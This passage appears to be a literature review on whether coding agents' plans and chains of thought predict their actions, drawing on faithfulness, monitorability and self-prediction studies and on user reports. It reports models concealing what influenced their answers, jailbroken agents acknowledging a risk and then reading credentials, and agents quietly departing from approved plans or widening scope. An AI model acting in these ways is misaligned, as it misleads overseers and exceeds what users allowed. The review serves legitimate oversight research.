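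*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) provides evidence that new guidance changes what a coding agent does. It describes LivePlan, a system that monitors a run and intervenes when the agent goes off course. Runs with and without LivePlan were very similar up to the intervention, often scoring 0.8 to 0.9 on the similarity measure, and less similar over the whole run. This held for every model and benchmark. Some of that drop might have happened without the intervention, since two runs of the same agent tend to diverge as they go on. LivePlan also ended 37 of 72 cases in which an agent was violating its plan, but the violation continued in the other 35. The paper also describes a risk with another system, SAGE, which can produce a wrong plan that leads the agent to pursue a problem that doesn't exist.

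None of these experiments gives a coding agent two plans that name different files and counts which files it edits. Li and colleagues' method would transfer fairly directly. A researcher could take a plan the agent wrote, replace one file with another plausible one, and run the agent several times with each version and several times with no plan. Finding two useful files to edit is harder than finding two useful records to read, though, because usually only one of the files contains the bug. If an agent opened the wrong file, saw that it was wrong and correctly went back to its first choice, the switch effect would be lower.

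## What research on the faithfulness of written reasoning shows about plans

Most research on whether to trust what a model writes about its own thinking is about chains of thought, and most of it uses question answering instead of code. The two classic tests are hint tests and intervention tests. Hint tests measure whether a model is honest about its reasons. Intervention tests measure the reasoning's influence on the answer by damaging the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. More recent work on monitorability examines what a reader can detect from the reasoning, which is closer to testing whether plans predict actions.

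### Hint tests

In a hint test, a researcher adds a cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model answers C only when the cue is present, the cue presumably changed the answer, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 and found that models wrote plausible explanations that left out the bias behind their answers. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025 on models trained to reason. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) summarises the 2025 result as models mentioning the hints they used in fewer than 20% of cases. The rate must have varied by model, because Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

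*Lie to Me* (2026) compares that 39% with its own 74.8% for the same model and suggests three reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated since the earlier test, and the judge model accepted a broader range of remarks as an acknowledgement. If wording and judging can nearly double the rate, a developer can't tell from either figure how often a coding agent's plan leaves out a reason. Even at the higher rate, DeepSeek-R1 did not mention about one in four of the hints that had influenced it.

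Reasoning training seems to make written reasoning more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models from three developers mentioned the cue more often than seven models without such training, which rarely did. It also compared pairs of responses where only one mentioned the cue. The shorter response was the one that left it out in 69% of pairs for the Gemini model, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen. Training a model to be brief could therefore also train it to leave out its reasons.

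Written reasoning can contribute to a model's answer even when it doesn't mention a hint that influenced that answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes reasoning that a hint test has labelled unfaithful, replaces all of it with three dots, and asks for the answer again. If the answer changes, the paper counts the reasoning as faithful because it was contributing to the answer. The two tests can disagree because a model may draw on several things at once and write down only some of them.

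### Truncating and corrupting the reasoning

The three-dots test comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions after writing a chain of thought averaging four sentences. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time.

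Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One question says that 30% of a population owns a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asks what share of the population has at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue, it arrived at 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. Inserting mistakes changed the most answers on nearly the same tasks as truncating the reasoning did.

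Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helps by giving the model more computing time or by carrying a code in its phrasing. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots gave the model the extra time but did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same. So the benefit seems to come from the content of the reasoning.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on the text when it can't do the task without it, which would also explain why dependence on the text differed so much between algebra and school science. If the same holds for coding, a strong agent's plan would have little effect on how it fixes a routine bug and more effect on how it does a hard job. But the 2023 model had no reasoning training and never called a tool, so this is only a guess about current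 agents.

The model's answers could also depend on its reasoning without the reasoning improving accuracy much. The model relied on its reasoning more on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, than on any other task except AQuA, but the reasoning raised its LogiQA accuracy by only one percentage point. Li and colleagues similarly found that agents' plans controlled their first lookup but did not clearly raise their success rate.

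### Reasoning that steers a model without being acknowledged

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of test in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open models for lists that almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave an absurd reason (Einstein is human and "I hate human"), and others gave a mild one (political groups have misused his name). Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

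| Model | Item listed, nothing inserted | Item listed, absurd reason | Item listed, mild reason | Influence admitted, absurd reason | Influence admitted, mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentence usually decided the answer, and the models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting to cover more fields of science. Hao and colleagues call this concealment. They counted an admission only if the model both stated the inserted reason and presented it as its own, so their admission rates are on the low side. They say both that they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing and that they asked it in all 30,000 runs with an inserted sentence. If they asked it every time, DeepSeek-R1's admission rates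 are too low, because it often kept the item on the list and had no omission to explain.

Readers would usually have predicted the missing item from the reasoning in these runs, but the later explanation alone would have taught them little about why it was missing. A developer who asks an agent why it edited a file that wasn't in the plan should therefore treat the reply as weak evidence and check the trajectory instead.

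In a smaller comparison, Hao and colleagues put the same instruction in the user's message instead, and the models attributed the omission to the user's request. An agent that receives an approved plan in its instructions may likewise attribute an edit to the plan, even if it would have made the edit anyway.

### Text that refuses and tool calls that go ahead

An agent's actions can be compared with what it writes. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools and requests they should have refused, such as fetching patient records or production passwords. Most prompts used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules. A program checked every tool call against fixed rules and searched the model's final message for refusal phrases.

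All six models sometimes refused in the final message after making a forbidden call. Such calls preceded 1.0% of Claude's refusals when the standing instructions stressed safety, and 79.3% of GPT-5.2's (211 of 266) when they encouraged tool use. Among all runs with requests the model should have refused, this happened in fewer than 10% for five of the models under every set of instructions, and in up to 28% for GPT-5.2. A second model agreed with 97.1% of a sample of the program's labels. Nearly all the disagreements were refusals that the program had missed, so these rates are more likely too low than too high.

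But the final message comes after the tool calls, so it isn't a forecast of them. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that a model may have fetched the data, seen what it was, and then declined to pass it on. This is more relevant to a coding agent's closing report than to its plan.

The reasoning before the call is more like a plan, and Cartagena and Teixeira searched it for cases where a model recognised a risk and went ahead. Their first measure used ten fixed text patterns and worked only for Claude and DeepSeek, the two models that exposed their reasoning. It missed many cases, so they also ran a keyword classifier over 4,972 runs that contained a forbidden call. The classifier classified 222 of Claude's 254 such runs (87%) as acknowledging the risk and then acting anyway.

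That percentage is only a rough guide. Nobody measured how often the classifier was wrong, and it put 99% of the legal cases in the same category, perhaps because words like "privilege" and "confidentiality" appear in any legal task. The tools were simulated and returned everything the models requested. Claude also failed much less often than the other models. With neutral instructions, it made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others, mostly because it often called no tools.

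In one run, Claude identified the jailbreak in its reasoning and noted that it should follow proper security practices. It then concluded that it would use the tools and leave any blocking to the access controls, and it tried to read four production credentials. The earlier reasoning suggested that Claude would refuse, but the conclusion predicted the tool call. Mouseli and Moayedi's agents also acted more on the conclusion of their reasoning than on the facts listed before it. A developer reading a plan should probably give the steps more weight than the section on risks, since an agent can list a risk and still take it.

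### Training that rewards only the result

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the published training recipes for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 mainly reward correct final answers and give no credit for valid intermediate steps. They tested how far the correctness of answers can diverge from the validity of steps, using small models trained on synthetic school arithmetic in which a program can check every step.

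The models learned by imitating valid worked solutions, so nothing in the training encouraged them to hide anything. On problems like those in training, correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid solutions passed every check on form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Another model, trained on solutions that belonged to different problems, still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, most of them short, without ever writing a valid solution.

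The models were tiny, the problems were artificial, and Puduppully and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. They also caution that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written solution is invalid. Still, the gap grew as the problems became less familiar. If coding agents behave similarly, a plan for an unusual codebase could be wrong about which module calls which, and the finished change could still pass its tests.

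Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined reinforcement learning more directly, in a model that writes a short justification and then steers a car. They compared the model on 200 driving scenes before and after training that rewarded it for staying close to an expert's path. An annotator judged whether the justifications had changed and whether they fitted the scene. The paths often improved even when the justification stayed the same or got worse. The groups of scenes were small and the researchers call the link between justification and driving inconclusive, but the training evidently could improve the driving without improving the text.

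Faithfulness can be behavioural or mechanistic. Behavioural faithfulness means that the observation, stated reasons, decision and action are consistent with one another, which an observer can judge from the record. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the action depends on the text, so that replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in a driving model's text makes the car turn right. A mechanistically faithful model will also be consistent, but a model can be consistent without its action depending on the text. Comparing a coding plan with the finished change tests only behavioural faithfulness. Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires an intervention, such as Li and colleagues' switched priorities.

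A developer who approves a plan unchanged needs only the behavioural kind, because a plan that reliably matches the edits predicts them whether or not it caused them. But a developer who crosses out a file or adds a step needs the mechanistic kind, because the correction will have no effect if the agent's actions don't depend on the plan.

### Monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another model that reads the text and looks for something specific, such as cheating on a test. Reasoning that fails a hint test can still be easy to monitor. If a model never mentions the hint but writes plainly that it will delete a failing test, a monitor looking for deleted tests will catch it. Honest reasoning can also be hard to monitor, for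 example if the model writes in a shorthand that nobody else can follow.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types. Intervention evaluations change something in the agent's situation and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the agent's behaviour changed. Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which one the agent used. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict a measurable fact about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The last type comes closest to testing whether a plan predicts behaviour, but the monitor knows in advance which property to look for, while a developer reading a plan wants to know everything that will change.

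Most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and in almost every setting a monitor did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability, which rose early in training. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect. At the same level of capability, a small model that reasons for longer tends to be easier to monitor than a large one that reasons briefly. Using the small model takes more computing time, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

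Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, split monitorability into legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to produce the same output. On difficult benchmarks, several frontier models scored high on both. Coverage would be a demanding standard for a plan, because an engineer would have to be able to produce roughly the same change from the plan without redoing the investigation.

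Training can erode these properties without any intention to hide things. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly while still answering correctly. On a set of hard science questions, its average score for legibility and coverage combined, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained it to make its reasoning more informative about its answers, which recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the saving in length. The reward for this second stage is close to a measure of predictive faithfulness. For one task, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output, and each output gets the score

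information = log [ P(output given its own reasoning) ÷ average P(output given each of the sampled reasonings) ]

(Anwar and colleagues also divide by the length of the output.) The same score would work for plans. Suppose an agent writes four plans for a task and carries out each one. If a particular change has a probability of 0.8 under its own plan and 0.2 under each of the other three, the average is 0.35, and the score is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. If all four plans only restate the agent's habits, the change is equally likely under each of them and the score is zero. Because the model itself supplies the probabilities, text could score well and still mean nothing to a person. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising the model when a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different outputs.

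Reasoning in newer models may also be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds that this finding rests largely on tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's system card reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The overview doesn't give a cause, and the decline doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. Still, the reassuring results of 2025 can't replace tests of a current model.

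### A plan is written for its reader

These monitoring results all concern the chain of thought, whereas an agent writes a plan for the user, much like an answer. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about what they had done, such as whether they had used a hint. Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning behind the new answers than when they saw only the answers. OpenAI concluded that the models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". It tried only a few question formats and calls the results preliminary, but they are a reason not to assume that a plan is as revealing as the reasoning behind it.

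A plan can leave out the agent's reasons and still predict its edits. Suppose a bug report mentions that a colleague suspects `session.py`. The agent's plan proposes a fix there and gives a diagnosis that doesn't mention the colleague, and the agent then edits `session.py` exactly as planned. A hint test would count this plan as unfaithful if the agent would have chosen another file without the remark. The developer would still have known which file was going to change, but might wrongly take the diagnosis as independent support for the colleague's suspicion. A plan can also give the agent's reasons honestly and fail to predict its edits, as in the earlier example of the export module that turned out to be generated by a script.

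### Do long tasks force the reasoning into text?

A more hopeful argument is that a model can't do hard, multi-step work without writing its reasoning down. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument by treating reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the result of the last and the model has to recognise when to stop. A standard language model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so one pass can't carry out a search of unlimited length. Writing down intermediate steps removes this limit because the model can read them back and continue. In an idealised setting, a model allowed to write a given number of tokens can simulate any computation with that number of steps.

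Some of the evidence fits this. Lanham and colleagues found that their model depended on its written reasoning much more for algebra than for easy science questions, and OpenAI's monitors did better when the reasoning was longer. But the text a model needs to write need not be readable or correct. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions in which they had shuffled a tenth of the words and symbols in the steps. It answered almost as accurately as one trained on intact solutions, even on problems harder than those in training, but none of the solutions it wrote passed the checks.

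The limit also depends on how developers build models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run the same layers several times before producing the next token, allowing more computation without more text. The safety researchers it describes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so, and notes that the usual faithfulness tests don't tell the two apart. A model that writes out its reasoning without needing to could stop doing so after later training.

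For plans, the more important limit is timing. Even if the argument holds, the model only has to write down what it needs by the time it acts. A coding agent can do this one step at a time, writing a few sentences of reasoning before each command and keeping the rest in files, test output and its earlier edits, so it doesn't need to have worked out the tenth edit when it writes the plan.

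## Tests of whether models can forecast their own actions

An agent can forecast its tenth edit before working out the details. Suppose it plans to fix the rounding in `invoice.py` and then run the billing tests, which should pass. That plan forecasts both what the agent will choose to do and how the code and tests will behave. The agent might edit a different file for no good reason, or it might follow the plan exactly and see the tests fail because another module rounds the same amount again. Researchers have tested both kinds of forecast, though mostly outside programming.

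### Asking a model how it behaves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own tendencies. They used nine behavioural evaluations, covering matters such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking policy while acting as an agent, and split each into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. It therefore scores well if it correctly predicts which subjects it gives way in most. The study covered nine models from six labs and tested three of them both with and without reasoning.

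The table gives the average correlations, by what the predictor got to see.

| Information given | Model about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 | – |
| Model's measured record on other conditions | +0.19 | – | – | +0.28 |
| Exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | – |

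More information improved the predictions, but models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted another model from that model's record better than it predicted itself from the same record. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour, without asking the target anything, gave +0.53. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models predicting themselves describe how AI assistants behave in general. Frontier models were no better at predicting themselves than smaller ones, though the margin of error allows for a small advantage.

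The models were also biased in their own favour. When a high rate of an action is harmful, they estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. If coding agents share this bias, a developer should be most careful with the reassuring parts of a plan, such as a promise not to change the public interface.

Models showed one hint of self-knowledge in the agent tasks. On two evaluations of policy-breaking, where most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, models scored +0.11 and +0.22 when predicting their own behavior, and −0.09 and +0.02 when predicting that of agents in general. But a similar advantage on two other evaluations in the development data disappeared in the final test, so these gaps may be noise too.

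This study measures how well models predict the average rates of their actions across many situations, while a plan concerns one task. In the agent evaluations, the models saw only the opening state, whereas a coding agent has usually read the relevant code before it writes a plan. The models also didn't have their forecasts in context when they acted, so the forecasts couldn't influence what they did. Plans should therefore predict actions better than these correlations suggest, at least on the points the agent settled while reading the code.

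### The dispute over privileged access

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) argued that some models know things about their own behaviour that no outsider could learn by watching them. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on examples) to answer questions about its own hypothetical replies, such as whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On new datasets, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o is the stronger model.

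The models' ability to predict their own behavior was narrow. Before fine-tuning, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 32.6% to 49.4%. The models failed when the question required reasoning over a long output, such as a story.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* objects that two models trained on different data differ in many ways, so one may predict itself better than the other can predict it, even without introspection. The 2025 study used no fine-tuning and compared each model with others that have nearly identical knowledge. When asked to judge language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, models gave answers that matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of the similar models. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence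 on models' privileged access to their own internal states mixed.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may correctly predict its own behavior by silently computing its reply and basing the prediction on it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that this would count as privileged access. But this method works only when the reply is short enough to compute silently. To forecast a coding run this way, a model would have to simulate dozens of its own commands and the result of each.

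Training could in principle teach agents to forecast their own actions. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records. But the training also changed that behaviour, so each model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before. A company that trained a coding agent to write accurate plans would have to measure the agent's behaviour again afterwards.

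*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested self-prediction without fine-tuning. In one task, models named a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of a reply they had not yet written, without first reasoning in text. Ten models got between 38.2% and 60.4% right. In another, models picked which of five paraphrased questions had produced one of their replies, and in a third, they wrote clues to help a fresh copy of themselves guess a secret word. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

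Naphade and colleagues' fourth task is the closest to planning. A model faces an ethical dilemma with two options and forecasts, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. For GPT-5.2, this forecast was much closer to the eventual choice than the answer the model gave when asked to choose at once. So a model can partly predict the outcome of its own reasoning, though the reasoning here involved no tools and no new information.

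A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute. A plan can be accurate because the agent has already looked at the code, or because the agent follows the plan as an instruction. The practical question is whether another model's plan, given the same investigation, would have predicted the agent's edits equally well.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

The closest existing design to a direct test of plans is counterfactual simulatability. An observer reads a model's explanation of one answer and predicts the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would infer that it will also answer yes for penguins. They scored explanations by

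precision = related questions where the reader's inference matches the model's answer ÷ related questions where the explanation supports an inference

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached about 80% precision on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4 once explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision did not correlate with how convincing people found the explanations. Similarly, how well a plan reads to a developer may be a poor guide to whether the agent will carry it out.

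That score has no baseline for accuracy without the explanation. Later studies added one, as Mayne and colleagues did for their simulatability gain. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge gained less because it already guessed more of the answers correctly without them. The gains also depended heavily on how the researchers constructed the related questions.

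Explanations can improve predictions on average and still mislead in some cases. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the commercial models they list, an explanation led all five of their predictor models to the wrong answer in 5.8% to 8.8% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it prefers not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

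They also tested whether the explanation has to come from the model being predicted. They replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations closed 30% to 36% of the gap to perfect prediction, and the substitutes closed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less, so most of the benefit did not depend on using the model's own explanation.

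Most of these results come from questions with two possible answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, which are more like coding. Across five observer models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, reading two Qwen models' ordinary explanations gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weak observers and hurt the strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

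### The same test for a coding plan

To run such a test on a coding agent, a researcher would let the agent investigate a repository and write its plan, then save a copy of the repository and the agent's context. An observer, either a developer or a model, would read the bug report and the code and predict which files the agent will change, whether it will add a test, and whether it will alter a function that other modules call. The observer would then read the plan and answer the same questions again. The researcher would run the agent several times from the saved copy and score both sets of answers. The difference between the scores is how much the plan improves predictions over the task-only baseline.

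The questions have to be about properties of the code change, since no observer could predict its exact text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) makes this point about news summaries, where a reader may infer that a summary will mention the Olympic opening ceremony but can't infer the wording.

A second model should write a plan from the same investigation. If that plan helps the observer just as much, the developer has learned about the bug rather than about this agent. The test also needs observers of different skill levels, since a plan that helps a newcomer to the codebase could mislead an experienced maintainer.

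After the agent writes its plan, the researcher could change the repository, for example by moving the faulty function to another file, and ask the observer what the agent will do now. This would test whether the plan conveys the agent's criteria as well as its steps.

Running a model repeatedly on the same task would show how well any observer could predict its actions. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit using a hypothetical predictor that always names the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would close 77.8% of the gap left by the baseline. The explanations closed 35.6%, a little under half as much. Mayne and colleagues describe extending their measure from classification to free text as an open problem, and a coding run is longer and more varied than most free text.

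Unlike an explanation, an approved plan can steer the agent. A coding version of these tests would therefore measure how well the plan predicts the agent's actions, whether because the agent knows what it will do or because the plan influences it.

### When the code doesn't respond as expected

An agent's later choices depend on what its tools return, so an agent that misjudges the code will also misjudge its own later actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, measures such misjudgements one step at a time. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict what a tool would return after a given action, and ran it as an agent on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before and after the training. Whenever the model's reasoning explicitly predicted what would happen next, they compared the prediction with the real result. After the training, the share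 of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the share of tasks solved rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

The figures cover only the turns where the model stated a prediction, and the training may have changed which turns those were. They also cover only predictions of the next result. If each prediction were independently right 78.3% of the time, five in a row would all be right 29% of the time. At 69.9%, that falls to 17%. This is only a rough guide to how quickly a plan could go out of date, because many wrong predictions do no harm and errors tend to cluster.

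Such an error ruined the agent's plan in one task. The agent had to set up a mail server, Postfix, to pass a mailing list's messages to another program, but Postfix rejected the list's address as an unknown user. Before the training, the model wrongly assumed that Postfix decides where to route a message before it checks the recipient, so it planned to fix the routing, did so, and kept trying variations until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check comes first, and added the address to the table of known recipients. Because the untrained model followed its plan, a reader of that plan would have correctly predicted its first edit, but would have been wrong to expect a working mail server.

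In that case the error came to light only when the agent ran its fix. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, used tasks where a program can check a plan without anybody carrying it out. Each of their 50 tasks, such as assigning web traffic to servers or patients to hospital beds, has a hidden formal model of what every action requires and changes. If γ is the function that gives the state after an action, and is undefined when the action is impossible, then a plan a₁, …, a_T is valid if

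sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) for every step t, and the final state s_T meets the goal

A plan is invalid if it sends traffic to a server that an earlier step has already filled, even if each step looks sensible alone. The agent can't carry out such a plan as written, so the plan can't correctly forecast the whole run. A valid plan can also be a wrong forecast, because the agent may abandon it.

GPT-4o reasoning step by step wrote valid plans for 77.5% of the 40 solvable tasks, the best result of any model and prompt. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of all plans for those tasks contained an impossible action. When agents chose one action at a time and an impossible action ended the run, the best agent solved 40%. These agents could have written a complete plan and then executed it, so the drop came from how they worked. They had a tool for checking the current state but used it before only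 7.3% of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed too confidently to actions before they had a full plan.

The other ten tasks were impossible, and the models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts. In the rest, they nearly always tried to do the task. A developer who asks for something a library can't do may similarly get a plan that looks like one for a possible task.

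The four models were older and had no reasoning training, so current coding agents may do much better. Each model attempted each task only once with each prompting method or agent design. The test was easier than coding in one respect, because the models received every rule in writing, while a coding agent has to discover how a codebase behaves. It was harder in another, because a failed action ended the run, while a failed command in coding usually returns an error message that the agent can learn from.

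Plan mode lets an agent check some of its assumptions early, for example by reproducing an error or reading a tool's version number. A developer can ask which steps are based on results the agent has already seen, and expect the agent to depart from the plan more often in the other steps.

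## Reports from users and teams of coding tools

Many developers have complained publicly that an agent's code did not match the plan they had approved. These complaints involve real projects and commercial products, whereas most of the experiments used benchmark tasks or simulations. But people have little reason to post about a plan that the agent followed, and developers who never compare the plan with the finished change may not notice a mismatch. The complaints are therefore better evidence of how agents depart from their plans than of how often they do.

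### Complaints on Reddit

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from eight Reddit communities, including those for users of Claude, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They used a language model to search the posts for delegation failures, meaning cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, whether or not the task succeeded. They told it to leave out success stories, service outages and complaints that a model wasn't good enough. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

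Execution deviation, the category closest to a broken plan, has 763 reports, 11.5% of the total. Only agents that kept running without making progress (1,017) and agents that broke an explicit instruction (863) had more reports. The researchers paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." But the category also includes agents that skipped or reordered steps the user merely expected, such as testing a fix, when there may have been no written plan, and it doesn't count these cases separately.

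Four other categories also bear on plans.

| Category | Reports | Share | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution deviation | 763 | 11.5% | departed from an agreed plan or an expected procedure |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | 498 | 7.5% | did work outside the task |
| Planning failure | 117 | 1.8% | proposed a plan that the user didn't want |
| Role boundary violation | 52 | 0.8% | acted outside its role, for example by editing in plan mode |
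| Environment adaptation failure | 35 | 0.5% | kept to a plan that events had made wrong |

Some of these complaints are about plans that may have predicted the agent's actions well. One user who reported a planning failure had spent a long time reviewing a plan because it kept proposing unnecessary parts, including a new email service when one already existed. The plan still showed the user what the agent intended to build before it wrote the code. An agent that follows an outdated plan also does what a reader of the plan would expect, even though the work is wrong.

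The boundary with scope expansion is less clear. If an approved plan lists three files and the agent changes seven, the complaint could go in either category. So the 763 reports probably include some cases without a plan and omit some cases with one.

Two of the researchers checked the model's sorting by labelling 95 posts by hand. Of the failures the model reported, 95% matched their labels, averaged over the categories, but it found only 66% of the failures they had identified. The model had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts, so it may have missed a larger share of failures in the full collection.

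Over the 18 months, the share of complaints that were about agents not following instructions, plans or procedures fell from 31.4% to 20.7%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now give them larger jobs, where wasted time and money are more noticeable. The share could also have fallen because other complaints grew faster. The researchers do not report a separate trend for departures from plans.

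These reports don't give a failure rate per plan, because nobody knows how many plans users in these communities approved. The 763 broken plans would be a rate of 7.6% if users approved 10,000 plans, and less than 0.01% if they approved 10 million.

### What 73 experienced users had seen

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who use agents heavily, 45% of them software engineers. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure and reported whether they had experienced each one, how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind. Participants reported having experienced the failure in 187 of the 365 ratings.

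Execution deviation doesn't stand out in the results. It is neither among the failures that Mittal and colleagues single out as the most commonly experienced, such as agents giving way to the user against the evidence (15 of 17 raters), nor among the three least common, the rarest of which was exposing private information (1 of 14). Raters judged two kinds of failure significantly more serious than the rest and three significantly less serious, and execution deviation was in neither group. With so few raters, though, the study could detect only large differences. For example, if 9 of 17 people have experienced a failure, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 31% to 74%.

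Across the 23 categories, participants tended to expect the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't but thought it plausible. Mittal and colleagues relate this to people's known tendency to give more weight to risks they have read about than to risks they have experienced. Another, simpler explanation is that people can report only the failures they noticed. Someone whose agent has often departed from its plans without their knowledge would truthfully answer that this had never happened to them.

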